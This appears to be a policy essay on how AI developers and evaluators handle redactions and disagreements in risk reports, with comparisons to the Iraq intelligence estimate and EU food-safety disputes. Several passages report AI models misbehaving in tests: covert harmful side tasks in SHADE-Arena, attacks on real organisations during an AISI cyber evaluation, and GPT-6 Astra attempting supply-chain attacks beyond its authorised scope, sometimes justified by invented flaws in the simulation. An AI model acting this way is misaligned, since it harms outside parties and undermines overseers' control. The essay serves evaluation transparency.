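In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that it planned to remove from the public version. The reviewers assessed these redactions on four criteria in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*:

- Scope: how much the developer removed, and what sort of information it was.
- Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the developer gave in public.
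- Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the removed text matters to any substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the developer.

METR's version of materiality is narrower than a test of whether readers need the text to check a conclusion. A removed passage could be the main support for a conclusion that both sides accept. The passage would be immaterial to any disagreement, but readers couldn't check the conclusion without it.

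Anthropic labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons." METR broadly accepted these labels, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

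Readers cannot test these judgements because they cannot see the passages, but they can learn more from a redaction in METR's own review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5. METR replied that the changes in scale and training were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. While Anthropic was checking the review, METR reworded this objection to reveal less about those changes. The table applies the four criteria to that edit.

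| Criterion | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Scope | The edit affected the wording of one minor issue. |
| Justification | Details of scale and training could help a rival improve its own models, so the edit passes the test for trade secrets. |
| Balance | Readers lose details of the changes but keep METR's objection and the reason for it. |
| Materiality | METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the removed information. Readers would still need it to check this particular objection. |

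The edit worked well because METR rewrote the sentence instead of deleting it. If METR had deleted it, readers would not have known that anyone had questioned the comparison between the two models.

The four criteria apply only to text that a developer removes from a report, but some important evidence never gets into the report. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions during the review, and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave each private answer out of the report. In one of the important answers, Anthropic said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws. Readers know about this answer only because METR included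 it in the review.

A report can have no redactions and still leave out most of its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. A reviewer should therefore list both the passages the developer removed and the important evidence it never included.

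### What readers can check in METR's November assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving had far more serious redactions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to ETV Bharat, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers whether they depended on redacted information.

The report's methodology section includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. They could not have done so if METR had simply shortened the report. But METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to remove.

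Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen. Mowshowitz reprints METR's shorter version, which lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld other relevant information from METR. A table of redactions cannot describe this missing evidence, because METR never received it.

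METR wrote that the report did not make the evidence transparent, because the public could not easily weigh the redacted material, compare it with other sources or reach its own conclusions. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considered ideal.

How much readers must rely on METR varies from one conclusion to another.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
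|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are growing about 1.9 times as fast as before | The estimate, its range and the results of other methods | The scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause this | METR's statement that it is confident | Anthropic's internal figures on compute |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Summaries of interviews and staff polls | How METR weighed these against the redacted evidence |
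| METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months | METR's warning that its view changed several times | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

The benchmark result is the easiest to check, but even this depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The Indian Express reports that the assessment included three recent internal models. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can run the same benchmarks and compare the scores. Readers cannot check the conclusion about bottlenecks in a similar way, and that conclusion matters most for predicting whether progress will accelerate further.

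McCandlish's agreement with many of METR's conclusions is somewhat reassuring, because he knows the evidence and METR reached its conclusions independently. But the two sides relied on much of the same internal data, so an error in that data could have misled both.

McCandlish, the officer responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions partly by arguing that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had chosen correctly, but said the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

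This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because the public would also lose if every developer sped up. It is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a less convincing one for withholding evidence of how large the speed-up is, unless that evidence would also reveal how Anthropic achieved it. The bottleneck analysis falls between these cases, because rivals could use it to decide where to invest, but it is also the evidence for one of METR's most worrying conclusions. The same redactions protect Anthropic's business, so readers cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. Anthropic could label each redaction as a safety or commercial matter and let METR say whether it agrees.

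Anthropic's newer terms for METR may lead to fewer redactions because they limit the grounds for redacting. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and began well before it. It therefore makes sense to wait for METR's first report under the new terms before judging them.

Redactions can distort the balance of evidence even when each one is justified. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold, seven in favour and three against. The developer removes five of the seven because they reveal how it trains models. Readers then see two pieces in favour and three against, and may conclude that the evaluator was wrong. The evaluator can prevent this by saying which conclusion the removed evidence supported overall.

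### Edits to the Hugging Face report

On 26 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published their report on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information, but the investigators told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Reuters reported that they also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, and readers cannot judge from a statement about removed text how much such changes matter. For example, a draft might open with the sentence "The company's monitoring missed the attack for two days," while the final version opens with the company's quick response and mentions the missed attack on page 20. The company would have removed nothing, but people who read only the first page would get a different impression.

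Some of the actual edits probably improved the report. OpenAI's staff know its systems well and could point out a confusing description or a misleading order of events. But readers cannot tell these edits from ones that softened the criticism.

The investigators also admitted that worry about deterring future invitations had influenced the report. The worry was serious, because the public might learn nothing about the next incident if no evaluator is let in. But it could justify softening any unfavourable finding by any amount, and it applies most strongly to the worst findings. It is also a poor ground for redaction because it protects no sensitive information.

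By admitting this, the investigators at least gave readers a reason to give more weight to the report's facts than to its tone. They could also have published a short list of the substantive changes, with who asked for each and why. The appendix to METR's March 2026 review could serve as a model, because it lists the objections that METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions, including two significant issues and six minor ones.

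Limits on access can also matter more than redactions. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The assurance that OpenAI removed nothing else important therefore applies only to what the investigators could find.

### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

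A dissent can also disappear when officials write a separate public document instead of redacting a classified one. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. Within days, the Central Intelligence Agency published an unclassified paper on the same subject, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war.

In the classified estimate, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was inadequate to support that judgement. It also doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy shared the doubt about the tubes but agreed with the majority about the nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence disagreed with the majority about Iraq's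 drones.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding it, but the State Department found the evidence inadequate. | "Most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding it. |
| Aluminium tubes | The State and Energy departments thought they were probably not for centrifuges. | "Some" specialists thought they were probably for conventional weapons. |
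| Drones | The Air Force did not think Iraq was building them mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons. | The paper omitted the dissent. |
| Chemical weapons | The agencies admitted having little specific information about Iraq's stockpile. | The paper omitted the admission. |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the classified estimate with the public paper in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). It concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgements to the public by removing caveats. For example, they had often written "we judge" or "we assess" in the estimate but dropped these words from the public paper, so opinions read like facts.

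The committee also criticised the paper for not naming the dissenting agencies. Many people regarded those agencies as the government's leading experts on the disputed subjects, including the Department of Energy on centrifuges and the Air Force on drones. A reader told only that "some" specialists disagree might assume they were a few stubborn analysts, but would probably take the dispute over the tubes more seriously on learning that the dissenters included the government's own centrifuge experts.

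Protecting intelligence sources does not explain these omissions well, because naming a dissenting department does not reveal where its information came from. In July 2003, four months after the invasion, the government declassified the estimate's key judgements, including the State Department's dissent. Some details may have been less sensitive by then, but officials could have disclosed in October 2002 that the department dissented.

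Inspectors later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it, so the State Department had been right to doubt the majority. But it had not objected to the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which also proved wrong. Publishing dissents shows readers where experts disagree, but it does not reveal mistakes that all the experts share.

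Anthropic similarly left its private doubts about the size of the speed-up out of the public version of its August 2026 risk report. In both cases, the public text had no black bar or footnote to mark the omission.

### Ways to keep a dissent visible

Developers can mark each redaction where the text was removed. In its public report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic marked each of the five redactions with a footnote. A more useful marker would also give the amount of text removed, the evaluator's view and a date for reconsidering the decision, for example: "Two paragraphs removed as a trade secret. The evaluator agrees with this label. Review due in June 2027." A review date is needed because the reason for a redaction may no longer apply once the developer fixes a flaw or competitors discover the same method.

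A separately written summary has no deletions to mark, so its author should compare it with the full report and check that it includes every important caveat. The dissenters should then approve the sentence that describes their view, and the summary should name any organisation they represent. The State Department's bureau would probably have rejected "most analysts" as a description of its position.

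Evaluators should also state near the top of a report whether the redactions are material, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. If they are, evaluators should give more detail. For example, they might write: "The developer removed evidence that made us more confident that its model has crossed the threshold. We also moved two findings out of the summary at its request." Readers would then know which conclusion the redactions affect, whether the missing evidence supports it, and whether the developer influenced the report's emphasis.

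These statements still depend on the evaluator's honesty, but a third party with an unredacted copy, such as another evaluator, a government body or a legislative committee, can check them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain METR's full report. The Senate committee could expose the weaknesses of the Iraq paper because it had access to both documents, but it published its findings 21 months after the public paper and more than a year after the war began. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before the vote, but they could not freely tell the public what was in it.

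The third party therefore needs permission to comment publicly as well as to read the unredacted version. The developer and evaluator could agree that the third party will say, within 30 days of publication, whether the public version fairly describes the disagreement. It could answer yes or no without revealing any secrets. If it answers no, the developer would have to correct the public version or explain why it refuses.

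The evaluator can also let readers detect later changes to the hidden text. Before the developer comments on the draft, the evaluator runs each section through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing even one word produces a different code. The evaluator publishes the codes but not the text. If the developer later allows a section to be released, anyone can calculate its code and confirm that the text is the original. The evaluator should add a long random string to each section before calculating its code. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short section and test each guess against the code.

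## When a government body is the evaluator

A government evaluator can sometimes read what a developer has removed from a public report, so it is well placed to judge disputes about risk. But it has its own reasons to keep quiet, and it answers to ministers as well as the public.

### How state evaluators differ from other assessors

Much government testing depends on the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In the United States, the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with the same two companies in August 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, reported the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

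Companies can be generous with access. OpenAI said that in 2025 it gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models, CyberScoop reported. An institute that embarrasses a company could lose that access, just as a nonprofit could, but a government has more bargaining power because it can threaten to legislate.

State evaluators may also rely on secret evidence. A US testing taskforce set up in 2024 included the National Security Agency, the Department of Defense and ten national laboratories, according to NIST. Suppose a developer and a government evaluator both find that a model gives slight help with one step in making a pathogen. The evaluator also knows from intelligence reports that a terrorist group is stuck on that step. It will judge the risk higher than the developer does, but it cannot publish the reason, so readers may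 think it is just more cautious.

Governments have interests of their own. NIST lists among CAISI's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. CAISI must therefore look for faults in American models while helping to protect their makers abroad. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The announcement acknowledged that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, but added in the same sentence that "huge strides are being made."

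People may read a government's silence as approval. If they know that a state institute tests new models, they may assume it would have stopped a dangerous one. But AISI and CAISI do not license models, and a company can release a model even if the testers had concerns about it.

### What AISI and CAISI publish

AISI says it shares "many" of its tools and findings, which implies that it withholds some. Its publications up to late October 2026 include evaluations of named models, research on companies' internal monitoring, and software that other evaluators can use.

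The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published evidence against itself. In July 2026, models in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI disclosed the incident with a technical report and promised to share more. Its follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), covers the most severe case, an attempted attack by an Anthropic model. The disclosure let outsiders criticise the set-up. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled the model developers' cyber safeguards, which in his view made the attacks unsurprising.

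AISI withholds some details that could do harm, including most of the transcripts from its persuasion experiments with Oxford. It may also know more about a model's abilities than it reports. In December 2026, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared."

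Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists AISI's caveats, which show how an evaluator can limit its own claims. The model's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. Readers especially need to know about the error because they could not have discovered it themselves.

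CAISI has published assessments of several Chinese models: DeepSeek's, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (jointly with AISI). It keeps some of its tests private. For example, NIST describes PortBench, which measures how well a model can rewrite software in another programming language, as a non-public evaluation that it will explain in more detail later. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training their models on it, but also prevents outsiders from repeating it.

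It is harder to tell who decides what to publish. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, so both institutes ultimately answer to politicians. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister received AISI's December findings before he gave a speech on AI, and that they were published the day after the speech. This does not show that he influenced them. AISI could remove the doubt by stating in each report who had editorial control.

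### The US study that stayed unpublished

In October 2024, a few dozen researchers tried to make several AI systems misbehave in a red-teaming exercise organised with NIST. WIRED reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to do so, and that their report had never been published. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), adding that the report had been due around January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions.

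Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The Department of Commerce and NIST declined to comment. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden.

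The timing fits the first explanation, but that explanation rests on unnamed sources, and the former employee's remark suggests the problem began before the change of government. In July 2025, the new administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing, but also for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from NIST's risk framework. Officials may therefore have been less worried about testing itself than about a report organised around the old framework.

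The public learned about this study because outsiders had taken part and could talk. If government staff had done the same work alone, perhaps with classified evidence, people outside government might not have known that a report was missing. Government evaluators therefore have as much reason as developers to announce each study, with a publication date, before it starts. If officials later cancel the report, they should say who decided and why.

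### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

A government may also be more willing to publish when the results suit it. In September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI concluded that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that CAISI described Chinese models as "adversary AI" in the evaluation, which followed a request in President Trump's AI Action Plan.

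CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Winsome Marketing, which reviewed the evaluation, objected that CAISI did not specify which narratives it had tested or how it had judged their accuracy. It added that the evaluation was harder to check independently because CAISI had developed some of the benchmarks for it with other federal agencies.

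A marketing firm is a weak source on test design, and CAISI did describe its benchmarks in the full evaluation, but the concern about checking the results is reasonable. Outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, but not a test that uses a private set of questions. A US agency's neutrality is also most open to doubt on political narratives.

A model's security flaws bear on its risks, but its popularity is mainly a commercial matter. By combining them in one verdict, CAISI made a safety assessment look partly like an argument for buying American models. This does not make the security findings wrong, but readers should judge them separately from the comparison of costs and downloads.

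CAISI has also found serious flaws in American products. CyberScoop reported that researchers working with OpenAI found a way to take over another user's AI agent with a 50% success rate. OpenAI provided that account. CAISI would be easier to trust if it published its findings on American and Chinese models in the same format, whether or not they suited the government.

### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

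In September 2026, AISI and OpenAI published results that seemed to rank the same two models in opposite orders. Both had tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of a hacking exercise and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave Astra very hard problems and planted two tempting targets nearby that it was not supposed to attack. The card reports that Astra never attacked them, while Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. Astra also did better in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, where it received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at "staying within its authorized scope."

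*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of AISI's test. AISI placed the models in simulated exercises where they had already failed repeatedly and seemed to have internet access. Astra tried to insert malicious code into outside software projects in 29% of runs, though no real project was at risk. Sol did so in 6% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, but AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

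| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Two services planted near the assigned problem | Simulated software projects on the internet |
| Attacks by GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29% |
| Attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6% |
| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
| Main limitation | It covers only two kinds of target | The model may have noticed the simulation |

The measurements do not contradict each other, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. A model could learn to leave nearby test equipment alone and still attack a distant project when it runs out of other options. Neither test used the safeguards, so their absence does not explain the difference.

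The conflict is over what the results show in general. OpenAI's statement about authorised scope makes no exception for the setting AISI tested, in which Astra did worse than Sol. OpenAI could have avoided the conflict by writing that Astra stayed within its limits better in the company's own tests, but that AISI had found serious violations in another setting.

AISI's comparison has weaknesses too. Astra sometimes detected flaws in the simulation and cited them as a reason for attacking. It seemed to do this more often than the older models, which may explain part of the increase. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as real, and it sometimes cited flaws that did not exist. The comparison also partly measures ability. Some runs ended because the model could not complete an early step, so a less capable model may look better behaved than it is.

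AISI also added a sentence to the ten scenarios that most often provoked attacks, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with the most severe behaviour then fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The headline of Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) therefore fits those four runs better than the 29% figure, which came from tests with less explicit instructions.

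OpenAI deserves credit for printing an earlier version of AISI's results in its system card on 3 September, with 60 severe cases in 499 runs of Astra. But that summary had no figure for Astra's predecessor, Sol, so readers could not tell that Astra had done worse until AISI published the comparison 25 days later, on 28 September. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, which more people probably read than the system card.

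On 9 September, OpenAI added a statement to the card that the absence of failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. This brought the two accounts closer together, but neither side had to explain to readers why their rankings differed.

### The EU rule for agencies that disagree

European food regulators do have to explain such differences. Under Article 30 of the EU's General Food Law, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must watch for early signs that its scientific opinions will differ from those of other public bodies. When it finds one, it must contact the other body, make sure they share all relevant scientific information, and identify the points likely to cause dispute.

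If a substantive disagreement remains, the two bodies must either resolve it or write a joint document that clarifies the contested scientific issues and identifies the relevant uncertainties in the data. The duty also applies to other EU agencies, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA and EFSA note in their joint report that the law requires the document to be published.

The procedure sometimes ends the dispute. EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) is a public register that marks each case as "solved" or "confirmed." Three of the first four cases were solved. The exception was a 2011 dispute with the French agency ANSES over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings. The European Commission raised that dispute with EFSA on 5 October 2011, and the two agencies had a joint report by 30 November (EFSA, 2011). They took about eight weeks, which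 is fast for two scientific agencies but would be slow for an AI developer.

### The thousandfold gap over bisphenol A

The rule was harder to apply in 2023, when EFSA and several other bodies disagreed about bisphenol A (BPA). EFSA sets a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without an appreciable health risk. In 2015, it set a temporary limit for BPA of 4 micrograms (4,000 nanograms) per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023, it cut this to 0.2 nanograms (*EFSA Significantly Lowers Tolerable Daily Intake of BPA; BfR Disagrees*). Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed 200 nanograms (BeverageDaily, *'Bisphenol A in food is a health risk'*, 2023), which was one-twentieth of EFSA's old limit and 1,000 times its new one.

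The main cause was a disagreement about what counts as harm. In one set of experiments, the offspring of mice exposed to bisphenol A had a higher share of certain immune cells in the spleen. EFSA treated this as the critical effect because such changes could lead to lung inflammation and autoimmune disease. BfR replied that the animals were healthy and showed no adverse effects, and it questioned whether the finding applied to humans. It based its limit on harm to sperm production in animals, which occurs at much higher doses.

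EFSA's calculation shows how much this choice mattered. In its *Scientific Opinion on the re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), it converted the dose that affected the mice into a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day. It then divided this by a safety factor of 50:

8.2 / 50 = 0.164, which rounds to 0.2 nanograms

The factor of 50 included an extra factor of 2 because EFSA thought that other effects might occur at even lower doses. Without it, the limit would have been 8.2/25, or about 0.33 nanograms, and BfR's figure would still have been about 600 times higher. To reach 200 nanograms with EFSA's full factor of 50, an assessor would have to start from 10,000 nanograms, about 1,200 times EFSA's starting dose. Different safety margins therefore explain little of the gap. Most of it comes from the choice of which effect to count and the conversion from animals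 to humans.

The disagreement also affected what regulators should do, because the same diet was a health concern under EFSA's new limit but roughly acceptable under BfR's. COT (2023), from the UK's toxicity committee, noted that average consumers of all ages took in roughly 100 to 1,000 times EFSA's new limit. This implies an intake of about 20 to 200 nanograms per kilogram a day, which is at or below BfR's limit.

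Interested parties used the dispute to support their own positions. The trade association Plastics Europe cited the criticism by other authorities to attack EFSA's method. Medical Xpress' *EU watchdogs disagree about health risk of Bisphenol A* (2023) reported that a French consumer group used EFSA's opinion to call for a ban on all bisphenols. The published disagreement did not prevent the EU from later banning bisphenol A in materials that touch food, according to COT (2026).

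The joint documents showed that the agencies disagreed about whether a change in immune cells was harmful, though they did not settle who was right. Without that explanation, readers might have mistaken the thousandfold difference for a calculation error or a sign that one agency was incompetent.

### A joint document for AISI and a developer

AISI and a developer could write a similar document whenever their public conclusions differ. An invented version for Astra might read:

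> OpenAI and AISI accept each other's measurements but disagree about whether Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes it does, based on its own tests and a simulation of ordinary coding work. AISI believes this does not hold when the model has failed at a hard task and appears to have internet access. Neither knows how far Astra's behaviour depended on noticing that it was in a simulation. They will run a more realistic version of both tests on both models and publish the results together.

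This is short enough to print in both the system card and AISI's report. A reader of either document would then learn about the other.

The first obstacle is that no law like Article 30 requires either side to take part. AISI could make a joint document a condition of testing, but a developer could then refuse the test. A law would be more dependable. Until there is one, AISI could publish its own account of the disagreement and leave space for the developer's reply.

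Public agencies such as BfR may defend their reputations, but they have no commercial stake in bisphenol A. A developer has a commercial reason to delay the document or argue over its wording. AISI would therefore need the same right as an outside evaluator to publish once a deadline passes.

Speed is a problem even when both sides cooperate. If OpenAI and AISI had started on 28 September and taken eight weeks, the document would have appeared on 23 November, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Government testers often see a model before release, so both sides could start the work then.

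Classified evidence is harder to handle because the developer's staff may not have clearance to see it. If they don't, the exchange of information that Article 30 relies on fails, and the company cannot answer the argument. AISI could at least tell readers that classified evidence affected its conclusion, and whether the evidence made AISI more or less worried. Officials can usually disclose that someone disagrees without revealing a source, as with the State Department's dissent over Iraq.

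Ministers may be the most difficult obstacle. A government seeking investment from a company may not want its own institute to contradict that company in public, and it can delay a report without formally suppressing it. A public register of every model the institute has tested, similar to EFSA's, would make such delays visible. Each entry could show whether a report is available, due or not planned, and whether the institute and the developer still disagree. The register could also include a note that a missing report does not mean approval. If the existence of a test is secret, the institute could still publish the yearly number of such tests.

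### Dissent in the International AI Safety Report

Governments also cooperate on the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and staff from AISI and the research institute Mila run its secretariat. The report's approach to disagreement is quite different from that of Article 30.

The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the chair ultimate responsibility for the text. An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD gave "technical feedback only." According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it.

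This arrangement keeps one government from vetoing a finding, and panel members can advise without committing their countries to the result. The update also discusses scientific uncertainty, for example about how well safeguards work in practice. But the disclaimer covers every sentence equally, so readers cannot use it to tell whether all 30 countries accepted a finding or several objected to it.

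That is a reasonable compromise for a review of published research, because readers can look up the studies and see who disagrees with whom. It would work badly for an assessment of a single model, where much of the evidence is private and it matters who dissents. If the UK's panel member thought a safeguard was weak because of AISI's unpublished tests, for instance, readers would want to know that the objection came from someone with access to those tests. The panel could let any member attach a short signed objection to a particular finding, with the chair's reply beside it.

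## How disclosed disagreement affects public trust

Developers and governments may fear that people will stop believing safety assessments if they see the assessors disagree. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how people react when experts admit uncertainty or contradict one another, mostly about health, the environment or official statistics. No published experiment appears to have tested reactions to a disclosed disagreement over an AI model's risks, so anyone writing such a disclosure has to extrapolate from other fields.

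### Trust and trustworthiness

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the communicator, from trust, which the audience gives. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim for well-placed trust, which means trusting reliable sources and doubting unreliable ones. A disclosure that lowers readers' trust in a weak risk report therefore serves this aim.

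An invented example shows how this differs from raising trust in general. Suppose developers publish 100 risk reports, 80 sound and 20 weak. Readers know these proportions but cannot tell which reports are weak, so they should give each one an 80% chance of being sound. Evaluators then publish objections to 15 of the weak reports and, mistakenly, to 8 of the sound ones.

| Reports | Sound | Weak | Chance that a report is sound |
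|---|---|---|---|
| With a published objection | 8 | 15 | 35% |
| Without one | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Trust in the disputed reports should fall from 80% to 35%, and trust in the others should rise to 94%. Although the average stays at 80%, a reader who relies only on undisputed reports now relies on 5 weak ones instead of 20, but also ignores 8 sound ones.

Most experiments on uncertainty compare average trust ratings without varying whether the source deserves to be trusted, so they can rarely show whether a change in trust was warranted. For example, if researchers showed people only a disputed report, they would record the fall in trust and might call it damage even if the report deserved less trust.

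Trust in a source can also rise while people become less willing to do what it recommends. Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested messages about a COVID-19 vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust. A developer that judged a disclosure only by whether customers still wanted its model would miss its effect on trust.

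### Numerical ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed tests of wording. In the first experiment, 1,122 people in the UK read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version gave a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added a warning that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower."

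Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the warning. The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 could be due to chance. Average trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively.

The researchers then pooled this experiment with three others. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. The last column of the table converts *d* into the chance that a random person who saw only the single number trusted it, or its source, more than a random person who also saw the uncertainty. This conversion assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve. A chance of 50% means no difference.

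| What readers saw | What they rated | *d* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | The number | −0.15 | 54% |
| A range | The source | −0.03 | 51% |
| A vague warning | The number | −0.55 | 65% |
| A vague warning | The source | −0.21 | 56% |

Reporting a range barely reduced trust in the source, but stating uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of these experiments.

The team also ran a test with about 1,500 readers on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The readers had chosen to take part, and most were men with university degrees, so they were not representative of the public.

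Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source. A warning about uncertainty without numbers lowered trust in both. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, a range also had little effect when the number was a forecast of deaths. The forecast result is relevant to AI because AI risk reports mostly concern harms that have not happened yet.

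The warnings in these experiments gave little idea of how large the uncertainty was, so they may have done badly because they were vague rather than because they were verbal. A precise sentence without numbers might do better. Readers also seem to judge the width of a range poorly. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width in another experiment, people did not see the number as more uncertain. A report that gives METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, should therefore explain that the low end is well short of a doubling and the high end is well past it.

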